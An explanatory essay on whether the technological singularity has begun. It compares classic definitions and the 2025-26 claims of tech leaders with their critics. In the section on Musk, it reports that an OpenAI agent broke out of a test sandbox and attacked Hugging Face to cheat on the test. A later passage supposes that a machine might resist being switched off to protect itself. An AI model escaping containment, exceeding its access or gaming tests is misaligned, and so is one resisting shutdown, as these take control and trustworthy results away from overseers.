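# Has the technological singularity already begun?

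## What is the technological singularity, and what would count as its beginning?

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point after which machine intelligence or technical change takes human affairs beyond what people can predict or control. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, often by growing without limit, and from physics, where it is the centre of a black hole. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied it to technology in a 1983 magazine article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. For most of its history the term has referred to a future event, but in 2025 and 2026 several heads of technology companies said that the singularity had begun.

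Whether the technological singularity has already begun depends a great deal on how it is defined. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature, including the moment when technical progress starts to slow down. Most of the debate, though, uses four definitions that appeared between 1958 and 2005.

### Four definitions

The oldest definition comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, since he puts quotation marks around the remark just before it but not around this one. Writers often print it as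 von Neumann's own words, and Kurzweil (2005) treats it that way in *The Singularity Is Near*. The definition is also vague, with no mention of thinking machines, no date, and no measure of how much change would be enough.

The statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition later writers often omit. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth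 century. According to organism.earth's page of quotations from Good, he also predicted that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", so he treated unpredictability as a consequence of the explosion rather than part of its definition.

The philosopher David Chalmers later laid the argument out in steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will come, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. In a reply to his commentators, Chalmers defines the singularity as the whole rapid rise to superintelligence, so a machine that slightly surpassed the best human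 minds and then stopped improving would not qualify.

An intelligence explosion requires more than a series of ever better machines, because each gain could be smaller than the one before. Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, used an analogy with nuclear fission to argue that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9, a first improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the chain dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. A machine that was excellent at AI research but hopeless at diplomacy could start such a chain, so an intelligence explosion could begin before anything ultraintelligent in Good's full sense existed.

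The intelligence explosion could start in one area before others. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or speeds up chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be the first to run without people, while the production loop has to wait for new factories. If the software loop is strong enough, it could produce accelerating progress by itself while factories still work at a human pace.

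Vinge kept Good's idea of a runaway but treated the arrival of a superhuman mind as the essential event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The mind could be a single computer, a large network together with its users, a person working so closely with a machine that the pair deserves to be called superhuman, or a person with a biologically improved brain. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, fast progress would bring only a "glut of technical riches" that nobody properly absorbed. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress.

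Vinge also listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace in months instead of decades. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Signs of its approach don't meet his definition of the singularity, so someone who counts the automation of office work as the beginning is using a different definition, though perhaps a good one.

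Kurzweil's singularity is a period when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly alters human life, and it involves people merging with their machines. In a set of questions and answers, he dates it to 2045 and says that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He calls the merger of people with technology that comes before "just the precursor". The publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), instead defines the singularity as people connecting their brains directly to AI and enhancing their intelligence a millionfold, which it says will happen by 2045.

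AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that nothing singles out a billion as the right multiple, since the events that Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s already look disruptive enough. The choice of multiple affects the date. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, so at one doubling a year, roughly the rate that Kurzweil gave for information technology, machines would reach a billion times all human brainpower thirty years after equalling it. He expected the doublings to speed up, which would shorten the gap but not eliminate it. The figure makes most sense as a generous upper bound on a looser threshold, at which machine intelligence far exceeds the sum of human brainpower.

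### Where the definitions conflict

Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. Kurzweil's accelerating-change school holds that technology helps produce more technology, so progress speeds up. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which let people date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds better than ours will make the future much stranger, and its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence-explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence improves technology, which in turn improves intelligence. Its strong claim is that this feedback runs away until it reaches superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another.

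Kurzweil's forecasts conflict with Vinge's account of the singularity. Kurzweil expects computers to be indistinguishable from people in intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He then extends his curves to the end of the century, when he expects the nonbiological part of human intelligence to be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Most of those roughly seventy years fall after the point where Vinge says that "our models must be discarded". The extrapolation is also hard to reconcile with a runaway explosion, because once machines do the research at machine speed, progress should be far faster than a trend set by human engineers.

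Kurzweil answers that people can think abstractly enough to say something meaningful about what comes after the singularity. He is partly right. Yudkowsky illustrates the event-horizon view with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, and forecasting total computing power is more like predicting the win than predicting the moves. Kurzweil also forecasts what superhuman minds will want, expecting them to have great respect for their biological heritage, and his answer doesn't cover forecasts of that kind.

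The same observation can support one account of the singularity and count against another. If machines surpassed the best human researchers and computing power kept doubling at its old rate for decades, that would fit Kurzweil's curves but suggest that the strong version of the intelligence explosion is wrong.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Something that doubles every 10 years is 1,024 times its original size after a century and about a million times after two. However long this continues, its size stays finite and the next doubling takes another 10 years.

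In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes 10 years, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … approaches 20, so infinitely many doublings fit within 20 years. Starting from a size of 1, the size after t years is 20/(20 − t), which is undefined at t = 20.

| Years elapsed | Size if every doubling takes 10 years | Size if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
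|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 19.98 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

Which of the two occurs depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. Sandberg uses the equation X′ = gX^φ, in which X is the amount of knowledge, X′ is its rate of growth and g is a constant. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. The economist Michael Kremer's model of population works like the second case. More people make more inventions and better technology feeds more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square.

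Real population growth departed from the hyperbolic pattern in the 1970s, and nothing became infinite. Sandberg thinks such models can still be useful. An infinity in the equations means that some new regime must take over before the predicted date, but the model can fit well until then. Discussing the name in slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) similarly noted that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing has to become infinite there.

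Chalmers calls the AI version of the hyperbola a speed explosion. Suppose AIs design the processors they run on, and each doubling of processor speed takes two years of work at the AIs' original speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole series fits within four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point. Chalmers reserves the "very strict" sense of "singularity" for speed and intelligence that go to infinity. He takes Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't require infinity, as the core sense.

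Kurzweil's curves also stay finite, as he says himself, even when the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He writes of reaching the "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes noticeable and then explosive, but a pure exponential has no knee. The apparent bend moves to another year when the vertical scale changes, so exponential growth alone can't date the beginning of anything. A hyperbola has an end date but no start date. The beginning would be a change in the pattern, when doubling times that had been steady start to shorten and keep shortening. Such a change could take years to detect. Five years into the example above, the exponential curve stands at 1.41 and the hyperbolic one at 1.33, too close to tell apart in noisy data.

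### Begun, completed, unstoppable

"The singularity is here" can mean that the process has begun, that it is complete, or that nobody can stop it any more. If it is complete, it must have begun, but otherwise the claims are independent and each needs its own evidence.

Vinge argued in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought it unstoppable even though he placed it at least a dozen years in the future. Kurzweil wrote in 2005, "We are now in the early stages of this transition", forty years before his own date for the singularity. A process that is well under way can still stop. Chalmers attaches to each of his premises the condition that no "defeater" intervenes, meaning a disaster, a loss of the will to go on, or active prevention. A nuclear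 war or an effective decision to halt the research would stop the process.

Vinge (2005) distinguished two speeds at which the transition could happen. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might still disagree about exactly when it started and finished. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. It would leave very little time for anyone to announce that it had begun, so people who say in interviews that the singularity has begun are committed to a soft takeoff.

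The comparison with an event horizon tends to blur these claims. Nothing, not even light, can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so outside observers can't see past it and travellers who cross it can't return. Vinge's school uses the first fact to argue that nobody can tell beforehand what a world with superhuman minds would be like. People who say that humanity has passed the event horizon usually mean the second, that there is no way back, which is a much stronger claim than "it has begun". A traveller crossing the horizon of a large black hole need not notice anything special, which makes the comparison attractive for describing a transition that feels ordinary from the inside. But physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass and spin, and nobody has a similar equation for technology, so the comparison isn't evidence that humanity has crossed such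 a boundary.

### Information processing and the systems that do it

An older line of thought focuses more on where the world's information processing takes place than on any single clever machine. Information processing means storing, transmitting or transforming information. Biological systems (organisms and brains) do it when a cell copies its DNA or a brain recognizes a familiar face from light on the retina. Social systems are groups of people such as markets, states and sciences. A market, for example, turns many separate decisions to buy and sell into a price that no single trader worked out. Technical systems are machines such as computers and networks. Kurzweil includes the biological and technical kinds in his six-epoch history of the universe.

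Brains and machines work so differently that it is hard to say which does more, and comparing their speed can give the opposite answer to comparing their connections. By Kurzweil's figures, signals in a mammal's brain travel at about 100 metres per second, while signals in a machine travel at close to the speed of light, about three million times as fast. But the brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at the same time.

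They also overlap. A laboratory that runs its experiments through a shared database is biological, social and technical at once, and Vinge thought that the Internet together with its users might reach the singularity first. But Vinge (2005) also called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and humanity is older than computers. If a collective can count as the superhuman mind, his definition has to require a new one created by technology. Otherwise, the singularity happened before computers existed.

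### What would meet each definition

The last two rows of the table cover hyperbolic growth and the shift of information processing to machines. Both come up in claims that the singularity has begun.

| Definition | Observation that would meet it | Observation that would count as its beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Human affairs cannot continue in their known form (von Neumann, as Ulam reports him) | Work, government and daily life no longer function in recognisable form | Technical change starts to make existing institutions unworkable |
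| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Machines design their successors without people, and the series reaches superintelligence | Each improvement that AI makes to AI triggers more than one further improvement of similar size |
| Superhuman intelligence (Vinge) | A new mind, whether machine, network or enhanced human, surpasses the best human minds | The same observation: the arrival of that mind is the beginning |
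| Machine intelligence far above the sum of human brainpower (Kurzweil) | Machines exceed all human intelligence together, by his figure a billionfold, and unenhanced people cannot follow technical progress | By his own account, the exponential trends already visible in 2005 |
| Hyperbolic growth | Doubling times shrink towards a fixed date until some limit or new regime intervenes | Doubling times that held steady start to shorten and keep shortening |
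| Shift of information processing | Machines do most of the processing that organisms and societies used to do | The machines' share rises persistently on a measure fixed in advance |

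## Who says that it has begun, and on what grounds?

Between June 2025 and December 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said first that the singularity had already begun, then that it was beginning, and finally that it was still to come. Elon Musk has said repeatedly since January 2026 that it has arrived, and the founders of the payments company Stripe date it to 1 January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, says only that we are in the "foothills". They seldom define "singularity", so readers have to infer each man's meaning from the evidence he cites.

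### Altman's changing dates

In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side". He explained that it could mean that no one can know when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. In June he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

His main evidence was that AI had begun to help people make better AI. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he thought that perhaps its most significant use was to speed up AI research. He conceded that this was different from a system rewriting its own code without people, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces more capable AI, which then does that work better. He also described an economic loop, in which the value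 that AI creates pays for more data centres to run more powerful AI. In a future loop, robots would build the factories that build more robots.

A productivity gain of that size doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has started. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then sped it up no further, progress would continue at twice its old rate. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to further improvements at least as large, and Altman gave no figures on whether that is happening.

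Altman also wrote that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is "one smooth curve". This explains why a singularity might feel ordinary to the people living through it, but it is hard to reconcile with the first line of his essay, because a smooth exponential has no point where anything takes off. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes the same curve but concludes that the impression of standing at a critical moment is no evidence that the moment is critical, because an exponential looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point. His argument wouldn't apply to a measured change in the growth rate, but Altman's essay doesn't contain one.

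Altman made predictions right after mentioning the event horizon in his essay, so he can't have meant a point beyond which prediction fails. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights, and it did. By early August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on a model that it said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The success of his forecast is further evidence that prediction had not already failed. That leaves the other meaning of an event horizon, a point of no return. Altman's only support for it is his remark that the least likely part of the work is already done, which is a reason to expect success but not to think that nobody could stop.

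The statement that made headlines came a year later, when Morse interviewed Altman on 25 July for *Sam Altman* (2026), a podcast episode on how to start a startup. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said. He based this mostly on the contrast with ten years earlier. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way".

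Sam Altman did not define the singularity, and news outlets defined it in different ways. ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) defines it as the moment when AI gets better results than people can. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* describes it as technology surpassing human intelligence and becoming harder to control. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* describes it as the point when people can no longer keep up with the speed at which AI improves itself. ABC's definition could easily be met while the other three were not.

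Altman then seemed to move the event into the future. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December. He was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong. He therefore wanted governments to limit how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, so that people could still understand the future and predict it well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he also wants AI laboratories to agree on limits to how fast AI can improve itself.

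Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, because the July one places us in the middle of the event and the December one places us just before it. Altman could reconcile them by saying that he used the word both for the gradual change he described in 2025, which by his account is well under way, and for self-improvement without people, which he called larval in 2025 and still treated in December 2026 as a button that nobody has pressed. On that reading, his view of the facts has been fairly steady and he has only changed what he applies the word to. But it also means that his July statement is no evidence that an intelligence explosion had begun. And if limits are needed so that people can *still* predict the future, he must think that they can predict it now.

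### Musk, Hassabis and the models that escaped

In late July 2026, Musk wrote on X, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent advances in AI, including an accident at OpenAI. During a test of its hacking skills, an agent running on two of the company's models broke out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software. It reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, to cheat on the test. According to Live Science, Musk also pointed to mathematical problems that AI had been the first to solve.

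The accident is the weaker of his two grounds. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would involve both losing control of an AI and the AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. Only the loss of control happened, and only briefly, because the models were working on a task that people had given them and OpenAI could shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the accident on poor network security. He told Live Science that engineers routinely build secure sandboxes and that he had helped design one for confidential health data.

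Jackson's second condition goes further than the older definitions. Good's machines could set off an intelligence explosion while working on assigned tasks, so the absence of independent goals doesn't show that no explosion is under way. Crowcroft's objection is stronger, because a model's escape from a badly built sandbox depends on the sandbox as well as the model, which makes it a poor measure of intelligence.

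The mathematical results are harder to dismiss, and they persuaded at least one academic outside the AI companies. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that the singularity might have been reached, citing AI models that solve problems people can't. Seth replies that the singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything", and that excelling at many tasks is not enough. He is right about Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity. "Superhuman at many things" is a much lower bar, and computers met versions of it decades ago in arithmetic and chess. But AI research alone could be enough to start an intelligence explosion, so the particular tasks on Musk's list matter more than their number.

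Musk's record also weakens his testimony. The psychologist Gary Marcus notes in his reply, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that Musk made the claim in January 2026, more or less made it in 2025, and was already making it in 2017. The accident at OpenAI happened in July 2026, so it can't have been his reason for any of those claims.

Hassabis told a company conference in May 2026 that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Readers have disagreed about whether this means the singularity has begun, since foothills come before a mountain but can also count as part of the range. Live Science reports that Hassabis thinks we are already in the early stages. Marcus, who rejects the claims of Altman and Musk, calls the phrase "safer". It is safer partly because it is vague about how much progress remains, and someone could have used it ten years ago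 or could use it ten years from now. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios. That term commits him to a rate of growth but not to a threshold.

### The Stripe letter

Only Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded Stripe, give a date for the beginning. TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026) summarises an interview from 24 February 2026 in which they discussed the company's annual letter and suggested that the current quarter might be the first of the singularity. Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* quotes Patrick Collison as saying that people would look back on the quarter that way. At the end of April, the brothers opened a company conference by proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity", according to the transcript of Stripe's *A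 conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. Stripe (2026) then wrote in a letter to investors of 19 August that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity".

The Collisons use the word "decided" and say the company has been "operating on that basis" ever since. They also call the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked". This reads more like a planning assumption than a finding. A company can sensibly plan for a change it can't prove if preparing unnecessarily would do less harm than being unprepared. Such a plan can be sensible even if the Collisons are wrong, so it doesn't show an outsider whether the singularity has begun.

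They base the claim on "a large inflection in long-run trends", and their only example is "a huge increase in the rate of new firm creation". They distinguish this from the "millenarian forecasts" that usually accompany the word "singularity". The passage contains nothing about superhuman minds or self-improving machines. It implies a break in growth, which would mark the start of hyperbolic growth if doubling times then kept shrinking.

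Their claim is therefore the easiest of all to test. Anyone can take a long series of new firms, extend the old trend past the end of 2025, and see whether the new figures lie far above it. But the letter doesn't give the size of the increase, the countries where it occurred, or how much the series had varied in earlier years. Patrick Collison also named the quarter less than eight weeks after it began, when hardly any of the evidence for a break in a long-run trend could have existed, though later figures might still have supported him.

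A break in the trend also isn't enough by itself to show that a singularity has begun. Suppose AI halves the work of starting a company, so twice as many people do it. The rate of new firms doubles, then settles at the higher level. The graph shows a sharp break, but growth doesn't keep accelerating. To tell this from the start of a singularity, you would have to watch the growth rate after the break, and by August there had been less than eight months to do so.

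The letter's many figures about Stripe include net revenue, which was 41% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year before. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that payments through Stripe grew 34% in 2025, the last year before the singularity by the Collisons' dating. Revenue and payment volume are not the same, but if they were comparable, growth would have accelerated mildly, with the doubling time falling from about 2.4 years to 2.0.

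The fastest growth in the letter is at OpenRouter, a service Stripe was buying that routes requests to different AI models. Its use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, had grown by 9% a week since the start of the year. At that rate, it doubles every eight weeks and would have grown about seventeenfold between New Year and the date of the letter. But a constant 9% a week is only exponential growth, and the figure covers one young company in a booming market.

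The Collisons caution that Stripe's figures don't represent the whole economy. Businesses on Stripe grow faster than the economy as a whole, they write, partly because of "selection effects", since innovative businesses are likelier to choose Stripe. They are also cautious about the trend they use to date the beginning of the singularity, and they don't claim that the process is unstoppable. They hope that AI will lead to more new companies that can compete with the old ones, and say that early data supports this, but add that "nothing is foreordained".

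Their picture of where it leads is surprisingly tame. They invite investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, up from somewhat more than $100 trillion today, and point out that the world would be 80% of the way there if output per person everywhere matched Ireland's, which is around $100,000. That would be an enormous gain for most people on Earth, but human affairs would still go on in their familiar form in a world where everyone was about as productive as the Irish are on paper.

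Gizmodo's writer mocked the letter, asking on what basis a middleman between businesses and banks could claim that AI had surpassed human capabilities. The Collisons don't claim this in the letter. The writer also complained that the letter's only meaningful evidence is the creation of new firms. That is nearly right, since the rest of the evidence concerns Stripe and its customers.

FT Alphaville, a *Financial Times* blog, makes a more useful criticism. It says the letter hardly discusses the singularity except in terms of company formation, and asks whether readers are supposed to imagine corporations as superintelligent entities that improve themselves. It also says that AI's effects on productivity and employment are barely visible so far in figures for the whole economy. It allows that these totals might hide a surge of entrepreneurs using AI, but also suggests that chatbots, which never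 call a plan dumb, are encouraging people to found companies that have no customers. Registrations of new firms would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether the firms survive, hire and sell anything, and nobody could know that in August for companies founded since January.

In the conversation at Stripe's April conference, speakers gave different grounds for dating the start of the singularity to the first quarter of 2026. Nat Friedman, an investor who works at Meta, agreed that it had started but called this "the slow part", because researchers still have to make decisions, hold meetings and sleep. He expected progress to speed up once AI did their work. His colleague Daniel Gross suggested that the date could also be justified because large businesses had begun to slow their use of AI out of concern for safety. Gross's best precedent for the singularity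 was China's entry into the world economy, which supplied goods at much lower cost. If that is the right comparison, something like a singularity already happened about twenty-five years ago. He concluded that "we don't really know what a singularity is".

### Tests that the critics apply

Marcus goes through the definitions one at a time and finds none of them met. Kurzweil's version requires people to have merged with computers, and they have not. People can also still look some way into the future. Marcus calls it "laughable" to think that AI has reached the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine. He considers ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries, and counts at most two that AI can do. He made this count before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. He adds that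 companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly hiring again.

Most of these are tests of whether the singularity is complete, not whether it has begun. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that the transition was in its early stages, so the absence of a merger in 2026 doesn't count against a beginning. On control, Marcus writes that "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off," and he thinks greed is the main reason we don't. But Vinge called the singularity unstoppable because he thought competition would keep everyone going. If greed is enough to keep the machines on, being able to switch them off is less reassuring than Marcus suggests.

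The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, comes closer to offering a test of whether the singularity has begun. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn on the job. He compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day at work. Continual learning is a specific capability, and its arrival would be newsworthy. But Bostrom also thinks that people could cross the event horizon without noticing. If he is right, neither Altman's confidence nor Marcus's is much evidence of whether the singularity has begun.

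Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that Altman is wrong. They question whether comparing human and machine intelligence makes sense at all, and The Week quotes their view that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This is a problem for any definition that requires a machine to overtake human intelligence in general. It barely affects the Stripe claim or the idea of an intelligence explosion, since neither depends on an overall ranking of people and machines.

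People who agree on a definition of the singularity can still disagree about whether it has been met. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports on two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed about whether AI had passed it.

### What the claimants stand to gain

Gizmodo notes that the people announcing the singularity either have money at stake in it or move that money around. Altman, Musk and Hassabis lead companies that build AI. The Stripe letter announced the purchase of OpenRouter, for more than $8 billion according to Axios, and cites "the vicissitudes of the singularity" as a reason to keep Stripe private.

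This makes their statements weaker evidence, because a statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disinterested expert would announce the singularity with a probability of 60% if it had begun and 5% if it hadn't, while an executive with something to sell would announce it with a probability of 60% if it had begun and 40% if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought the claim 10% likely should move to about 57% after hearing the expert, but only to about 14% after hearing the executive. An executive's statement can therefore be weak evidence even if the executive is honest.

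None of this affects an argument that other people can check. Whether the number of new firms broke from its trend in January, for example, doesn't depend on who points it out. A stake in AI also doesn't determine what someone will say. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Insiders have also seen unreleased models, but that is more a reason to want their data published than to take their word for it.

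### Which definition each claim relies on

In his 2025 essay, Altman relies mainly on Kurzweil's idea of a long exponential and a little on Good's feedback loop. In his December statement, he relies on Good's loop alone, and by that standard he puts the singularity in the future. Friedman uses the same mechanism but counts the slow period before it as part of the singularity. He and Altman in December therefore differ mostly on when the singularity starts, and both positions depend on how much AI research machines now do on their own.

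Musk and Romano rely on a weakened form of Vinge's definition, which requires superhuman performance at many tasks rather than a superhuman mind. The Collisons rely on a break in economic growth, which none of the classic definitions mentions, though it could be an early sign of the upheaval that von Neumann had in mind. Hassabis's remark about foothills and Altman's July remark are too vague to match to any of these definitions. Nobody on the list bases their case on how much of the world's information processing has moved from living beings and societies to machines.

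## Is information processing passing from living beings and societies to machines?

The argument that information processing is passing to machines comes mainly from biologists and predates the recent announcements by almost a decade. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) wrote in *Information in the Biosphere* that "we are already in the midst of a major evolutionary transition", one that merges technology, biology and society. A major evolutionary transition, such as the rise of multicellular life, creates a new level of organisation by changing how living things store and pass on information.

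Gillings and colleagues argue from the history of life that another transition in information processing is under way. In their account, life first stored its genetic information in RNA and then switched to DNA, which cells copy more accurately. Animals later evolved nervous systems and began to learn behaviour from one another, and people added language, writing and printing. Each new method depended on the older ones, since speech requires a brain and a brain requires DNA to develop. Digital technology is another new method of storing and copying information, and people already rely on it.

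Their evidence that this is already happening is a list of functions people have handed to machines. Drivers trust their lives to anti-lock brakes, and air passengers trust theirs to autopilots. Algorithms execute most stock-market transactions and help run electricity grids. One in three American marriages begins online, which gives software a role in human reproduction.

They foresee two possible outcomes. Biological and digital information could compete through natural selection, or they could fuse into a higher-level organism in which each does the informational tasks that suit it, with little conflict. They equate this organism with the technological singularity. Machines could compete without becoming self-aware. A system that makes good decisions about an assigned task might protect its own existence because it can't finish the task if someone switches it off.

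Gillings and colleagues also point out that the transitions have come faster and faster. By their dates, complex cells appeared about a billion years after DNA replaced RNA, and multicellular organisms with nervous systems about two billion years after that. Brains capable of language took another 500 million years, writing another 100,000, and the printing press another 4,500. Finally, nearly all stored information was converted to digital form in less than 30 years. But that figure is the time one change took to spread, while the others are intervals between changes. The interval between the printing press and the digital computer was about 500 years. It is still the shortest in the series, but it is about a ninth of the previous interval, whereas 30 years would be 1/150 of it.

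### Genes and digital code

The comparison between genes and digital code covers five properties: storage, replication, expression, selection and variation.

Storage is the simplest case. DNA is a sequence written in four chemical letters, and a computer file is a sequence of zeros and ones, so each can store the contents of the other. One byte can hold four letters of DNA. Biologists have made a bacterial genome from sequence data stored on a computer and used it to run a living cell.

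Digital code can be copied more accurately than genetic code. Copying RNA introduces roughly one error in every ten thousand to one million letters, and copying DNA one in every hundred million to ten billion. Digital copying can reach one error in 10^17, and engineers can choose the rate. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that the error rate over a noisy channel can be made as small as desired if the transmission rate stays below the channel's capacity. The copying of culture improved in a similar way, from speech, which drifts quickly, to scribes and then to print.

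Information is expressed when something acts on it. Genes are expressed as bodies and behaviour. Software is expressed when it selects what people see online, sets prices, assigns repair work to engineers on Hong Kong's subway or delivers a course of psychotherapy.

Selection happens when some information is copied more than the rest. Some social media posts spread to millions of people, while most are never copied. Gillings and colleagues call this process more Lamarckian than Darwinian, meaning that changes acquired along the way are passed on and many are deliberate. A Wikipedia editor, for example, changes a page on purpose, whereas a mutation is random.

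Variation also arises differently in digital code than in genes. Copying errors are so rare in digital code that they contribute little per copy, though copying is so fast that they may still add up. Most novelty comes from recombination. Animals can usually combine their genes only with those of their own species, but a program can in principle combine any digital information with any other, as when an algorithm composes music in the style of Mozart.

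The analogy between genes and digital information is weakest in the link between the information and the machinery that copies it. Genes carry the instructions for that machinery, but a popular video contains no instructions for building phones or data centres. It spreads because people want to watch it, and people build the equipment. Digital selection therefore still depends largely on human choices, which makes much of it a faster form of cultural evolution. Gillings and colleagues give one example of mostly automatic selection, the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software.

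Machines have nonetheless changed cultural evolution. Memes are words, ideas, habits and other pieces of culture that people copy from one another, and for most of history they could exist only in minds and social institutions. According to *Cognition spaces* (2026), machines can now copy memes quickly and with few resources, and explore far more variants than people could. This is the clearest case of machines beginning to share a social function, though people still supply most of the memes and decide which ones matter to them.

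### What makes a transition major

The theory behind the argument comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who counted eight transitions in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* lists the first five: replicating molecules came together in primitive cells, separate genes joined into chromosomes, DNA took over from RNA, simple cells gave rise to complex ones, and sexual reproduction evolved. The other three are the origins of multicellular organisms, colonies in which most members don't breed, and human societies with language.

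These changes mattered because they altered what evolution could do next. For example, a gene that copies itself independently can spread in ways that harm its neighbours, but genes linked in a chromosome replicate at the same time and are inherited together. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* explains that ordinary selection for this kind of stability could have produced chromosomes, and that organisms with chromosomes could then evolve gene networks that independent replicators could never have evolved.

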